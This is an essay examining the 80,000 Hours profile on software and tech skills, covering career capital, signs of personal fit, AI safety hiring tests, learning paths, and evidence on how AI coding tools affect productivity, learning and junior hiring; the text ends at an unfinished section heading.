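# The 80,000 Hours profile on software and tech skills, and its routes into AI safety

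## What the profile says and why it treats coding as career capital

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to help with large global problems. Two Oxford students started it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It now mostly helps people work on the risks of advanced AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also makes grants on AI risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, Coefficient Giving has contributed more than £20 million, at least ten times as much as any other donor.

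The 80,000 Hours website has a series of skill profiles, each explaining why a broad set of abilities is useful, how to judge whether it suits you, how to learn it and where to apply it. The profile on software and tech skills first appeared on 18 September 2023 as Benjamin Hilton's *Programming*. Hilton was a research analyst at 80,000 Hours and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, had earlier worked as a policy adviser in the British civil service. An update on 15 December 2023 retitled the profile *Software and tech skills*. The update seems to have broadened the title more than the advice, since the two versions have nearly the same headings in the same order and the audio narration grew by only about a minute.

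On 14 February 2024 Hilton promoted the profile in *Our new series on building skills*, which listed software and tech skills as one of eight skill sets. The other seven were policy and political skills, organisation-building, research, communicating ideas, experience with an emerging power (chiefly China), engineering, and expertise relevant to a top problem. The list no longer includes engineering.

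The software profile itself hardly changed between 80,000 Hours' April 2026 and August 2026 copies. The only differences are a new sentence that sends readers interested in chemical, biomedical or electrical engineering to a separate article, and new names for four linked career reviews (for instance, "Information security in high-impact areas" became "AI security"). The 80,000 Hours archive still gives December 2023 as the date of the last update, so it evidently does not log edits this small.

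One likely reason for the neglect is a change of strategy. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Existing articles would stay online, but those on other topics would get less attention. This would better explain the neglect of a page on global health than of this profile, which leads straight into AI safety. In August 2026, the profile's advice about the software job market still dated mostly from 2023.

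### What the profile recommends

80,000 Hours' *Software and tech skills* defines the skill in a deliberately loose way, as what "your grandma would call 'being good at computers.'" It includes basic programming, data science, and machine learning (ML) engineering, which means building, training and testing machine learning systems in code. It also includes information security, which means protecting data and computer systems from theft, tampering and misuse.

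A career with these skills typically has three steps. A person learns to code, at university or on their own, and then looks for a job with good mentors. They may then specialise, for example in machine learning or information security. Finally, they apply the skills to a pressing problem. There is no rule for when to stop learning and start applying. Someone who can already program a little should look for jobs that offer both, and choose based on the openings they find.

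The choice of problem comes before the choice of job, because 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is probably the biggest driver of a person's impact. Once readers have a view on that, they can choose among five uses of the skill:

- Research. Much technical research on these problems relies heavily on code, AI safety research above all. Some of it also takes research training or specialist knowledge, of AI hardware for instance.
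- ML engineering for AI safety. Engineers work side by side with most researchers in the field, and many organisations draw no clear line between the two jobs.
- Software for organisations that work on pressing problems, from global health to nuclear war. The engineer builds something for other people to use, such as an app or a website.
- Protecting sensitive information, such as harmful genetic sequences or powerful AI technology, where a breach could be disastrous.
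- Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. Skilled engineers at big technology companies can earn $300,000 a year or more, and quantitative hedge funds and startups probably pay best.

The list is a bit uneven. Research and ML engineering overlap almost completely in AI safety, and earning to give uses the salary, rather than the skill, to help solve a problem. The list also leaves out technical AI governance, the technical work that lets people design, check and enforce rules for AI. 80,000 Hours covered that in a separate career review, *Technical governance*, in June 2026.

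The profile also claims, more modestly, that basic programming helps in almost any career, because there is nearly always a task to automate or data to analyse. This is probably its easiest claim to accept.

### Why skills come first

Career capital is 80,000 Hours' term for whatever puts a person in a better position to have an impact later. It has five components: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway (savings). 80,000 Hours added character, the newest component, when it relaunched its career guide in 2023. In the same revision, it stopped telling readers that it was a mistake not to build transferable career capital. It advised them instead to get good at something useful, and coding fit both the old advice and the new.

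Hilton puts skills ahead of the other four components because "build useful skills" works as a rule of thumb for gaining the rest. In the launch post, he grants that people also have to sell their skills and meet the right people, through degrees, public demo projects, conferences or a following on Twitter, but he says all of this gets much easier for someone who already has something useful to offer. He credits part of the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had written a post on building aptitudes.

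Readers may take the rule of thumb too literally. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog essay written five years before the series, raised this worry about 80,000 Hours' earlier talk of a "skill gap". It argues that much of the value of getting into Harvard or the startup programme Y Combinator comes from signalling and from access to networks and money. People who hear that the world is short of skills may neglect these vaguer advantages and do worse in the long run.

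Hilton has a fairly good reply for programming, since a programmer can show working code to a stranger. The reply is weaker where people need a connection to gain the skill, because they often become good by working under someone who already is. The profile allows for this by recommending jobs with "great mentorship" and by counting a network, some prestige and an easier route to a US work visa among the benefits of a computer science degree.

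Hilton also launched the series because 80,000 Hours believed that many readers had come away from its site underrating career capital and trying to have an impact right away. 80,000 Hours thinks that a few jobs do far more good than the typical one and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so people who skip it lose much more impact later than they gain now. It also thinks that building career capital conflicts less with having an impact now than it seems to, because good training often involves working directly on an important problem. It advises young people in particular to usually put career capital first. According to an older 80,000 Hours article, most people seem to have little impact in their first couple of jobs, and productivity in most fields seems to peak between 40 and 50.

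This position depends on how much training raises a person's later impact and how many years they have left to use it. Suppose someone has T years left in which their work can matter, spends t of them training with no impact, and afterwards has m times the yearly impact they would have had without the training. Training increases their total impact if m(T − t) > T, or m > T/(T − t). For four years of training and a 40-year career, m only has to exceed 1.11. If the person has eight years left, m has to exceed 2, or 1.5 if they have half their normal impact while training. Heavy tails make a large m believable. A small T would weaken the argument, and people who expect powerful AI soon have reason to think T is small.

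Hilton did not think this changed much. He wrote that building career capital mattered even for people working on urgent problems, and that whether to do a PhD in machine learning did not depend much on when one expected advanced AI to arrive. Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) had argued the same the year before. But by the arithmetic above, timelines matter a great deal once T is not much longer than the course. Nobody should plan around a single date, and fit matters a lot for a PhD, but these are reasons not to overreact to forecasts and don't show that timelines matter little.

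80,000 Hours has since moved towards a middle position on career capital. In *Career capital*, a chapter of its career guide dated May 2026, co-founder Benjamin Todd warns against neglecting career capital, but also against "generically accumulating credentials for years" when AI could change the world so fast. That month he told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior government official should time their impact differently because they have such different leverage today. He sketched three scenarios for when AI might outperform people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades away.

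This most weakens the older point that productivity peaks late. 80,000 Hours thinks AI will likely be able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, an estimate it describes as conservative. Someone who graduated at 22 in 2023, when Hilton's profile came out, will turn 40 in 2041. The case for a skill that people can learn quickly is weakened much less. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* suggests spending 3 to 12 months on a crash course or portfolio project in something employers value and can verify. Even with only eight useful years left, a full year of training is worthwhile if it raises later impact by about 15%.

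### The argument in four premises

Hilton doesn't set out his case for software skills as a formal argument. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. Many of the world's most important problems have software-related bottlenecks.
2. People can find out cheaply whether programming suits them.
3. People can learn the skill in a reasonable time and employers pay well for it, so those who never reach a high-impact job still have a good fallback.
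4. A good programmer can move fairly easily from one use of the skill to another.

If all four are true, learning to code is a sensible early bet for someone who wants to help but doesn't yet know how. The possible gain is large, a first attempt requires little investment, and the person is still employable if it fails.

A bottleneck is a missing input that limits progress, in this case people with a certain skill. 80,000 Hours offers three examples: ML engineers in AI safety research, security experts in reducing the risk of engineered pandemics, and software engineers at nonprofits that work on poverty or climate change. The third claim is weaker than the other two. Nonprofits "often" need software engineers, but they also need accountants, and engineers are a bottleneck only if hiring one more would speed up the work more than hiring someone in another role. Two findings would count against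 the premise that engineers are a bottleneck: employers having plenty of strong applicants for each engineering post, or naming other shortages first when asked. These findings could easily differ from problem to problem.

Hilton's claim that people can easily test their fit for coding rests on how little it takes to begin. In under 20 minutes, a complete beginner can write a Python program that reminds them to take a break every two hours. Hilton also names some advance signs of fit, such as attention to detail, but he thinks the best test is to try. In *The most useful skills for making a difference*, the index page of the series, 80,000 Hours reasons that the listed skills probably differ little in usefulness while a person's fit for them differs a lot. If so, a quick test of fit largely settles which skill to learn. The claim that fit is easy to test would fail if a beginner's experience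 were a poor guide to the job, so that people who enjoyed their first scripts were often bad at research engineering or security work, or hated it.

80,000 Hours now gives fit slightly less weight. In November 2024, it told readers in the index to choose "primarily" by what they could be best at. The 80,000 Hours copy from August 2026 adds a second criterion, what is "most likely to be useful in future", but the FAQ further down the page still includes advice to focus on fit.

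The fallback is the premise most exposed to changes in the job market. 80,000 Hours reports advising many people who became junior software engineers in less than a year through a bootcamp, a short intensive course. A lasting fall in junior hiring or programmers' pay would weaken the premise, as would AI tools that do the work employers used to give to beginners. 80,000 Hours' own 2026 career guide raises doubts about learning to code. The fallback could also fail at the same time as the main plan. Someone who can't find work as an ML engineer because AI has taken over the coding may find that ordinary software jobs have disappeared for the same reason, and with them the chance to earn to give.

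The profile claims only that being "a great programmer" lets a person move around "most" of the five categories relatively easily, and some of them, like protecting dangerous information, take more specialised skills. Everyone else has the fallback, so an average programmer may have the salary without the mobility. Specialising, the optional middle step of the career, could also reduce mobility, since three years spent on web applications may count for little with an AI safety team or a security team. Hiring records would settle whether programming skills transfer as the profile assumes. The assumption is doubtful if such teams mostly recruit people who already have years of experience in exactly that work.

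## Signs of fit and how to test them

80,000 Hours tells readers to choose a skill by personal fit, meaning whether they can learn the skill quickly, stick with it and have a chance of excelling. It defines fit for a job more narrowly. *Personal fit*, an older article, defines it as a person's long-term productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of the 2026 career guide, defines it as how well someone expects to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field.

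Both job definitions are about future performance, so interest, credentials and present ability are only evidence of fit. Someone who has coded since age 12 will outdo a newcomer at first, even if the newcomer is the better fit. So 80,000 Hours advises people to judge their fit by how fast they improve compared with others who have similar experience, rather than by their current level.

80,000 Hours treats fit as a multiplier, so a person's total impact is the average impact of an option times their fit for it. If someone would be twice as productive as average in one job and only average in another, the second job needs twice the average impact to match the first. 80,000 Hours gives no figures to show why the skills on its list should differ so little in usefulness, and argues only that each is broad enough to have many uses.

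The comparison also has to cover other skills, because testing only programming can't show a reader whether they would be better at another. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 career review *Software engineering*, Hilton warns that lots of people will enjoy programming and be good at it, but might be even better at something else.

### Predictions, trials and other people's judgements

Hilton's profile lists four signs of fit that people can check before they write any code: being able to break a problem into logical parts and test hypotheses about it, being willing to try many different solutions, paying close attention to detail, and having broadly good quantitative skills. The first resembles debugging. When a program prints the wrong total, the programmer guesses which part is at fault, checks a value halfway through, and narrows the search.

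These four are predictions. Once someone has started, they can also judge their fit by their marks, their finished projects and whether they are progressing faster than many of their peers, which is an especially good sign. At work, the clearest result on 80,000 Hours' list is building things that others can use without the builder's help.

Most of the other workplace signs are judgements by other people. 80,000 Hours tells readers to look for job offers from organisations they would like to work for, promotion within two years, excellent reviews, growing responsibility, and colleagues who bring them problems or ask them to teach. It also suggests asking superiors for an honest assessment, where a good answer would be "top 10%" of the people they can imagine in the role. These signs apply about as well to accountants as to programmers. They also overlap, since a manager who thinks highly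 of someone will probably write the good review, recommend the promotion and give them more responsibility. An offer from another employer is more independent evidence.

Research on hiring gives some idea of which evidence of fit to trust. 80,000 Hours reproduces results from a 2022 meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, which compared how strongly employers' selection methods correlate with later job performance (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Work samples, where the candidate does a short piece of the job, scored 0.33, and tests of general cognitive ability 0.31. Matching people to jobs by interests scored 0.24, and years of experience only 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance.

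A work sample barely beats a reasoning test, so this evidence supports "just try it" less than one might expect. But the figures come from job applicants, who already think they might suit the work. Complete beginners vary much more, so they should learn more from a trial, including whether they can stand doing the work for hours. People who have hired programmers are probably the best judges of fit, if they have seen some of the beginner's real work. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five such opinions. A beginner's own rating of their attention to detail is probably the least useful, because they have little to compare it with.

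### Coding in spare time

Hilton also writes that people who enjoy coding enough to want to do it both as a job and in their spare time are likely to be a good fit, because the very best software engineers often practise a huge amount.

Coding for fun can be common among outstanding engineers without making an engineer who does it likely to be outstanding. Suppose one engineer in 20 is outstanding, and that 80% of outstanding engineers and 30% of the rest code for fun. An engineer who codes for fun then has about a 12% chance of being outstanding. That is more than double the starting 5%, so coding for fun is evidence of being outstanding, but the chance is still low. Hilton only concludes that such a person is a good fit, which is a weaker claim and easier to believe.

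It's also unclear whether practice makes people good or people practise because they are already good and enjoy succeeding. Those who found programming dull have mostly left the profession, so we can't see how they would have done with the same hours of practice. A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues, which 80,000 Hours cites in a footnote, found that deliberate practice explained about 20% of the variation in performance in fields like sport, chess and music, and about 1% in other professions. Researchers dispute the exact size of the effect, and evening coding projects may not count as deliberate practice.

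Not coding in your spare time is much weaker evidence of poor fit than coding in it is of good fit. One commenter on *AI safety needs great engineers*, a 2021 post by an Anthropic employee, described themselves as an experienced engineer who wanted to do this work but could only offer part-time remote hours because they were raising a child. Hilton's test doesn't rule such people out, because he asks whether they would *want* to code in their spare time. A dull first month isn't conclusive either, since he tells readers in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* that enjoyment can follow expertise and that they should practise for a while before giving up.

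### What predicts learning to program

Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, tested whether learning Python resembles learning a foreign language. They gave 36 adults ten 45-minute sessions of an online course. Beforehand they measured language aptitude (how readily someone picks up a foreign language), numeracy, and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Afterwards the learners wrote a rock-paper-scissors game, which three raters scored, and took a 50-question test. The correlations were:

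| Measured beforehand | Speed of learning | Quality of code | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Language aptitude | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Numeracy | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

On their own, language aptitude and numeracy predicted about equally well. But the paper's best-known result comes from statistical models that combined all the measures, one model for each outcome. In these, general cognitive abilities explained 34% of the variation on average, language aptitude 17% and numeracy only 2%. Prat and colleagues concluded that programming courses may overrate mathematics.

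The 2% may understate the role of numeracy. Their method adds predictors one at a time and measures only how much each explains beyond the earlier ones, so it attributes to numeracy little of what numeracy shares with reasoning. The models also used data from as few as 28 people. With samples this small, a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75, and the ranking of language over numbers could easily reverse in another group.

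Later studies found more evidence that mathematical skill predicts programming ability. *The cognition of programming* (2023) followed 282 students through an introductory university course and found that algebra, logical reasoning and vocabulary learning predicted how well they programmed. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested students with no programming background before a semester-long course and found that logical reasoning and arithmetic predicted what they knew at the end, but language comprehension did not. This conflicts with Prat's result less than it seems to, because understanding one's own language is a different ability from learning a new one, and vocabulary learning did predict performance in the larger study.

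Spatial ability may also be a sign of fit. *Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) cites work by Endres and colleagues, who found that reading and spatial skills each correlated with programming skill after an 11-week course.

The first of Hilton's four signs has the best support. Reasoning ability is linked to programming skill in nearly every study, and Mertens and Colunga (2025) found that young children who were better at breaking problems into parts were also better at programming. But those children also had more programming experience, which may have taught them the skill. Quantitative ability has decent support, but the evidence is too limited to justify turning away someone who is weak at maths but learns languages quickly. None of these researchers directly tested willingness to try many solutions or attention to detail. They also followed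 learners no further than the end of a course, and a person can do well in a first course without becoming a good engineer.

### How much programmers differ

How much all this matters depends on how much better good programmers are than average ones. Hilton makes a slightly stronger claim about this in the profile than he did in 2022, when he wrote that "a few" software engineers "could be" significantly better than average. He now writes that "some" of them "are", though he still says only that this seems likely.

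80,000 Hours' evidence is mostly about occupations other than software. According to its informal research review, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the top 10% of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average each. At the other extreme, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity in a sample of Y Combinator startups. The 80,000 Hours career guide places software engineering among the complex jobs where differences are especially noticeable.

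One reason to expect this is that software often fails if any one part fails. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a programmer who gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time, and one who gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time. The small difference in skill triples the output. Testing and code review shrink the gap by letting the weaker programmer catch and fix mistakes.

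There are also reasons to doubt very large differences in ability. 80,000 Hours points out that luck can produce a huge spread in past results without anyone being predictably better. A commenter on the full version of the review, *How much does performance differ between people*, objected that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median is probably only a little more talented, in a winner-takes-most market. The same applies to an engineer whose startup succeeds. Results also depend on colleagues. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after another firm poached them.

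Among Prat's beginners, the fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. This is a modest gap between the extremes of a group, although a fixed set of easy lessons leaves little room for a larger one. In an ordinary engineering job, good fit probably multiplies a person's output by two or three, and the factor may be larger in research.

### Two hiring tests

In its review of technical research, 80,000 Hours quotes two more specific tests for AI safety work. The first comes from a 2022 hiring post by DeepMind's safety teams, which said they would probably want to interview anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Reproducing a paper means building the system from the published description and checking whether it gets the same results.

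The second comes from an Anthropic hiring manager, who would immediately interview anyone who could, within a few weeks, write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library. It probably originated in *AI safety needs great engineers*, which asks whether readers could write a "substantial pull request" (a proposed change to shared code) for such a library, or could get there with a month or two of effort. The author liked the test because it was very close to the team's daily work.

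80,000 Hours words the test inconsistently. Its 2022 review of software engineering refers to "a new feature" or "a bug", while its AI safety review gives the demanding version in one place and a milder one further down. The difference matters because a newcomer can fix a trivial bug in an afternoon. In either version, passing only earns an interview, and the Anthropic employee meant the test for engineers to apply to themselves.

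Both tests date from before coding agents could do much of the work. An agent can now write most of a replication, so a finished one is weaker evidence about the person who submits it. "A few hundred hours" was also a guess about someone working largely unaided, and 80,000 Hours quotes it without adjustment. A replication can still show whether the person notices when something is wrong, for example when the numbers match the paper only because test data leaked into training. The library test has lost somewhat less of its value if the maintainers accept the change, because experienced strangers have then judged it and questioned its author.

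Employers have also had to adapt to AI. Anthropic has a take-home test that asks engineers to speed up a program, and it has redesigned the test to make it harder to pass with AI. The original version had seemed to work, and the candidate with by far the highest score did well in the job, though this is evidence from only one hire. Anthropic also bans AI help in live interviews, unless it tells candidates otherwise, to see how they think through problems in real time.

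Engineering skill still seems to be in demand. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told podcast host Rob Wiblin that putting safety features into the Gemini models requires working around hundreds of interacting constraints, which raises the need for software engineers relative to machine learning researchers. A self-test for 2026 should probably reflect this. For example, someone could let an agent write the code for a replication, predict in writing what will happen when they change one part of the experiment, run the changed experiment, and explain any surprise without help.

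### How a beginner might use the signs

Suppose a 26-year-old French teacher has never programmed and was average at maths. She starts with the four predictions, which take her an evening. She is methodical, patient with failed attempts and quick to spot a missing accent, so she has three of the four signs. Her average maths is a mild warning and her ease with languages is mildly encouraging, but neither is a reason to skip the trial.

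She writes the 20-minute break reminder and works through a beginner's course, then spends four weeks building a vocabulary quiz for her pupils. She writes the first version without AI, because otherwise she would mostly be testing the AI. She records how long she takes to find each bug, and checks whether that time falls between the first week and the fourth. She also checks whether pupils can use the quiz without asking her how.

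Next she takes an evening class to compare her pace with that of others who started when she did. She shows the quiz to five working programmers, at least one of whom has hired people, and asks what they would expect of someone with a month's practice. She also spends four weeks writing articles for the public, since communicating ideas is on the same list of skills and she may be better at it.

If she falls behind the class on every project and dreads the next one, she has good reason to choose the writing. If she keeps pace and wants to continue, a longer course or applying for junior jobs would be a sensible next step, and she will learn more from employers' answers than from another month alone. The DeepMind and Anthropic tests become useful once she can program well, which will probably take a year or more, so she would learn almost nothing about her fit from failing them in her second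 month.

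## Learning the skills, and what they are worth as AI writes code

For someone who has tried programming and wants to continue, 80,000 Hours suggests a path that costs little at first. After writing a first script, the learner takes a free beginners' course, *Automate the Boring Stuff with Python*, and then an introductory computer science course, such as those MIT and Stanford have put online. Another course on the list, Udacity's *Intro to Theoretical Computer Science*, is an odd choice at this stage because it is mostly about which problems are hard for computers to solve.

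The next steps are projects with other people, and then open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. These steps teach beginners to work with unfamiliar code, which they can't learn from a program they wrote alone and know line by line. Someone fixing a bug in a large open-source project spends most of the time finding the bug and working out what else a change would break. Experienced strangers also review the fix.

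### Bootcamps, degrees and internships

Bootcamps try to get people with little programming background into the highest-paid job they can within a couple of months. 80,000 Hours calls them a great way in, but warns that some are poor and that, according to some critics, bootcamp graduates have worse long-term prospects because they lack a deep understanding of computer science. A bootcamp mainly offers quick entry to a junior job, so it loses more of its value than a degree does when employers stop hiring juniors.

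A computer science degree adds theory, structure and practice in lower-level languages like C, as well as a network and prestige. It takes several years, which is a smaller sacrifice for an 18-year-old than for someone who would have to leave a good job. The time also matters more than it did in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of the 2026 career guide, recommends skills that are fast to learn relative to their value, because the job market may start to change faster. Its example of a risky choice is eight years of medical school, and a computing degree carries a smaller risk of the same kind.

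Internships teach working habits that degrees often leave out, such as using version control, which records every change to a program and lets several people combine their work. An internship takes only a few months, so the main difficulty is getting one.

### A first neural network

People who want to specialise in machine learning can start with video lectures or a practical course like fast.ai, then build something in PyTorch, a widely used package for neural networks. Hilton's first network was a "3-layer convolutional neural network with L2 regularisation" that classified characters from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The program receives each 28-by-28-pixel image as 784 numbers and predicts which digit it shows.

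A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies each pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds the results. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right gives a large number where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so it detects vertical edges. Later layers combine edges into loops and corners, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the ten digits.

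At first the weights are random and the answers are useless. Training changes the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −ln p + λ Σw²

p is the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. If p is 0.9, the first term is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. The second term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of the training images. λ sets the strength of the penalty. PyTorch calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times, then tests the network on images that were not used in training.

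Large language models learn through the same basic loop, so the exercise teaches more than digit recognition. It also teaches learners to notice mistakes. An untrained network should give each digit a probability of about 10%, so if the first term of the loss starts far from 2.3, that suggests a bug. If accuracy is near-perfect on the training images but much lower on new ones, the network has probably memorised the training images. But a network this small trains in minutes on a laptop, so the exercise teaches nothing about spreading a model over hundreds of chips or choosing which experiment to run. An AI agent could write the whole program almost at once, but a learner would gain little by handing it over.

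In the example, calculus gives the direction of each step, linear algebra describes the layers, and probability gives the loss. 80,000 Hours considers maths much less important than programming and practical machine learning, and advises people to learn it by solving exercises rather than reading explanations.

Most people enter information security through a computing degree with some security courses, but this isn't required. Google's *Foundations of Cybersecurity* is a short introduction. Data science combines programming with statistics. Its bootcamps mainly recruit people with science PhDs, and 80,000 Hours suggests that these PhDs consider other uses of software skills first.

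### How far the tools have moved

The profile has only a few lines on AI-assisted coding. 80,000 Hours recommends the code editor Cursor, the paid version of ChatGPT, and GitHub Copilot, which writes code based on the programmer's comments. The organization thought it "reasonably likely" that many future software jobs would depend heavily on such tools.

That now looks too cautious. The profile describes assistants that suggest code to a person, whereas agents such as Claude Code and Codex take on a whole task, editing files, running tests and correcting their own errors. In February 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In April, METR published early evidence that agents could complete some coding tasks that take weeks.

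A learner needs to know both whether AI coding tools make programmers faster and whether people who learn with them end up able to program, since the answers may differ.

### Trials of speed

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. But the task was small and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar ones.

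In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on work closer to a real job. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown applies to old models and to people who knew their code extremely well. The misjudgement is more worrying for a learner, who has even less to compare their progress with.

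METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

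METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing tasks are likely the ones where AI helps most, so the real speed-up was probably larger than the estimates.

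Later evidence points the same way, though none of it measures the full effect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Given how wrong the developers were in 2025, it is easier to believe that AI raised the value of respondents' work than that it did so by this much.

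### Trials of learning

The best evidence on learning comes from a trial at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

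According to Anthropic, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. This 17-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but may be slightly overstated, since the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The participants using AI therefore learned less, and although they finished about two minutes sooner, that could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

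How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
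| Had AI debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the result may reflect good programmers asking better questions.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result applies best to working programmers who are learning a new tool. An earlier pilot with 20 people provides slight evidence about weaker programmers. Several of those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the AI group finished much faster, but the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main trial, measured in standard deviations. After that, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it didn't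 measure what they would remember a month later.

Studies of other learners are consistent with this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left their later ability without AI flat or lower, depending on how they used it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite contest teams. Struggling users may have turned to AI more, so this study is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

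A beginner should probably attempt a task first, ask AI to explain problems rather than fix them, and regularly write some code without its help. This takes more discipline than it seems. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Whether the skill still sells

80,000 Hours says at the start of its 2026 chapter that ten years ago it told many people to learn to code, and that this worked out well for those who did. The number of employed software developers in the United States rose from 1.353 million in 2015 to 2.077 million in 2024, an increase of 54%, or about 5% a year. But the figures cover developers of all ages, so they don't show how easily a beginner could find a first job in 2024.

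*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% gap compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young programmers lost their jobs. If employment had grown by 10% among the less exposed, a 19% gap would mean that it had fallen by about 11% among the exposed. The exposed occupations also include many outside software, such as customer service. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, relays the study's further cautions that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather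 than layoffs, that it shrinks after allowing for education, and that part of it began before generative AI was widespread. But a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US survey data for June to August 2026. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, nor a significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. This finding and the payroll figures can both be true, because a computing graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but is missing from the programming payroll. The payroll figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to learn to code.

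In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours reports signs of falling hiring for the most junior engineers, alongside rising senior employment and average wages. The wage trend is harder to interpret because an average can rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, if a firm has ten juniors on $80,000 and ten seniors on $200,000, its average salary is $140,000. If it stops replacing juniors until five are left, the average becomes $160,000.

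This weakens earning to give as a fallback. 80,000 Hours wrote in the profile that earning to give means "you'll always have a pretty good backup plan". That is still roughly true for an experienced engineer, and the donations can be useful. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 amazing projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter, and that money would help it hire. But the $300,000 salaries go to skilled people at big technology companies, most of whom needed a junior job first, so a newcomer shouldn't count on the fallback until they have a junior job.

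### Four kinds of skill that may gain value

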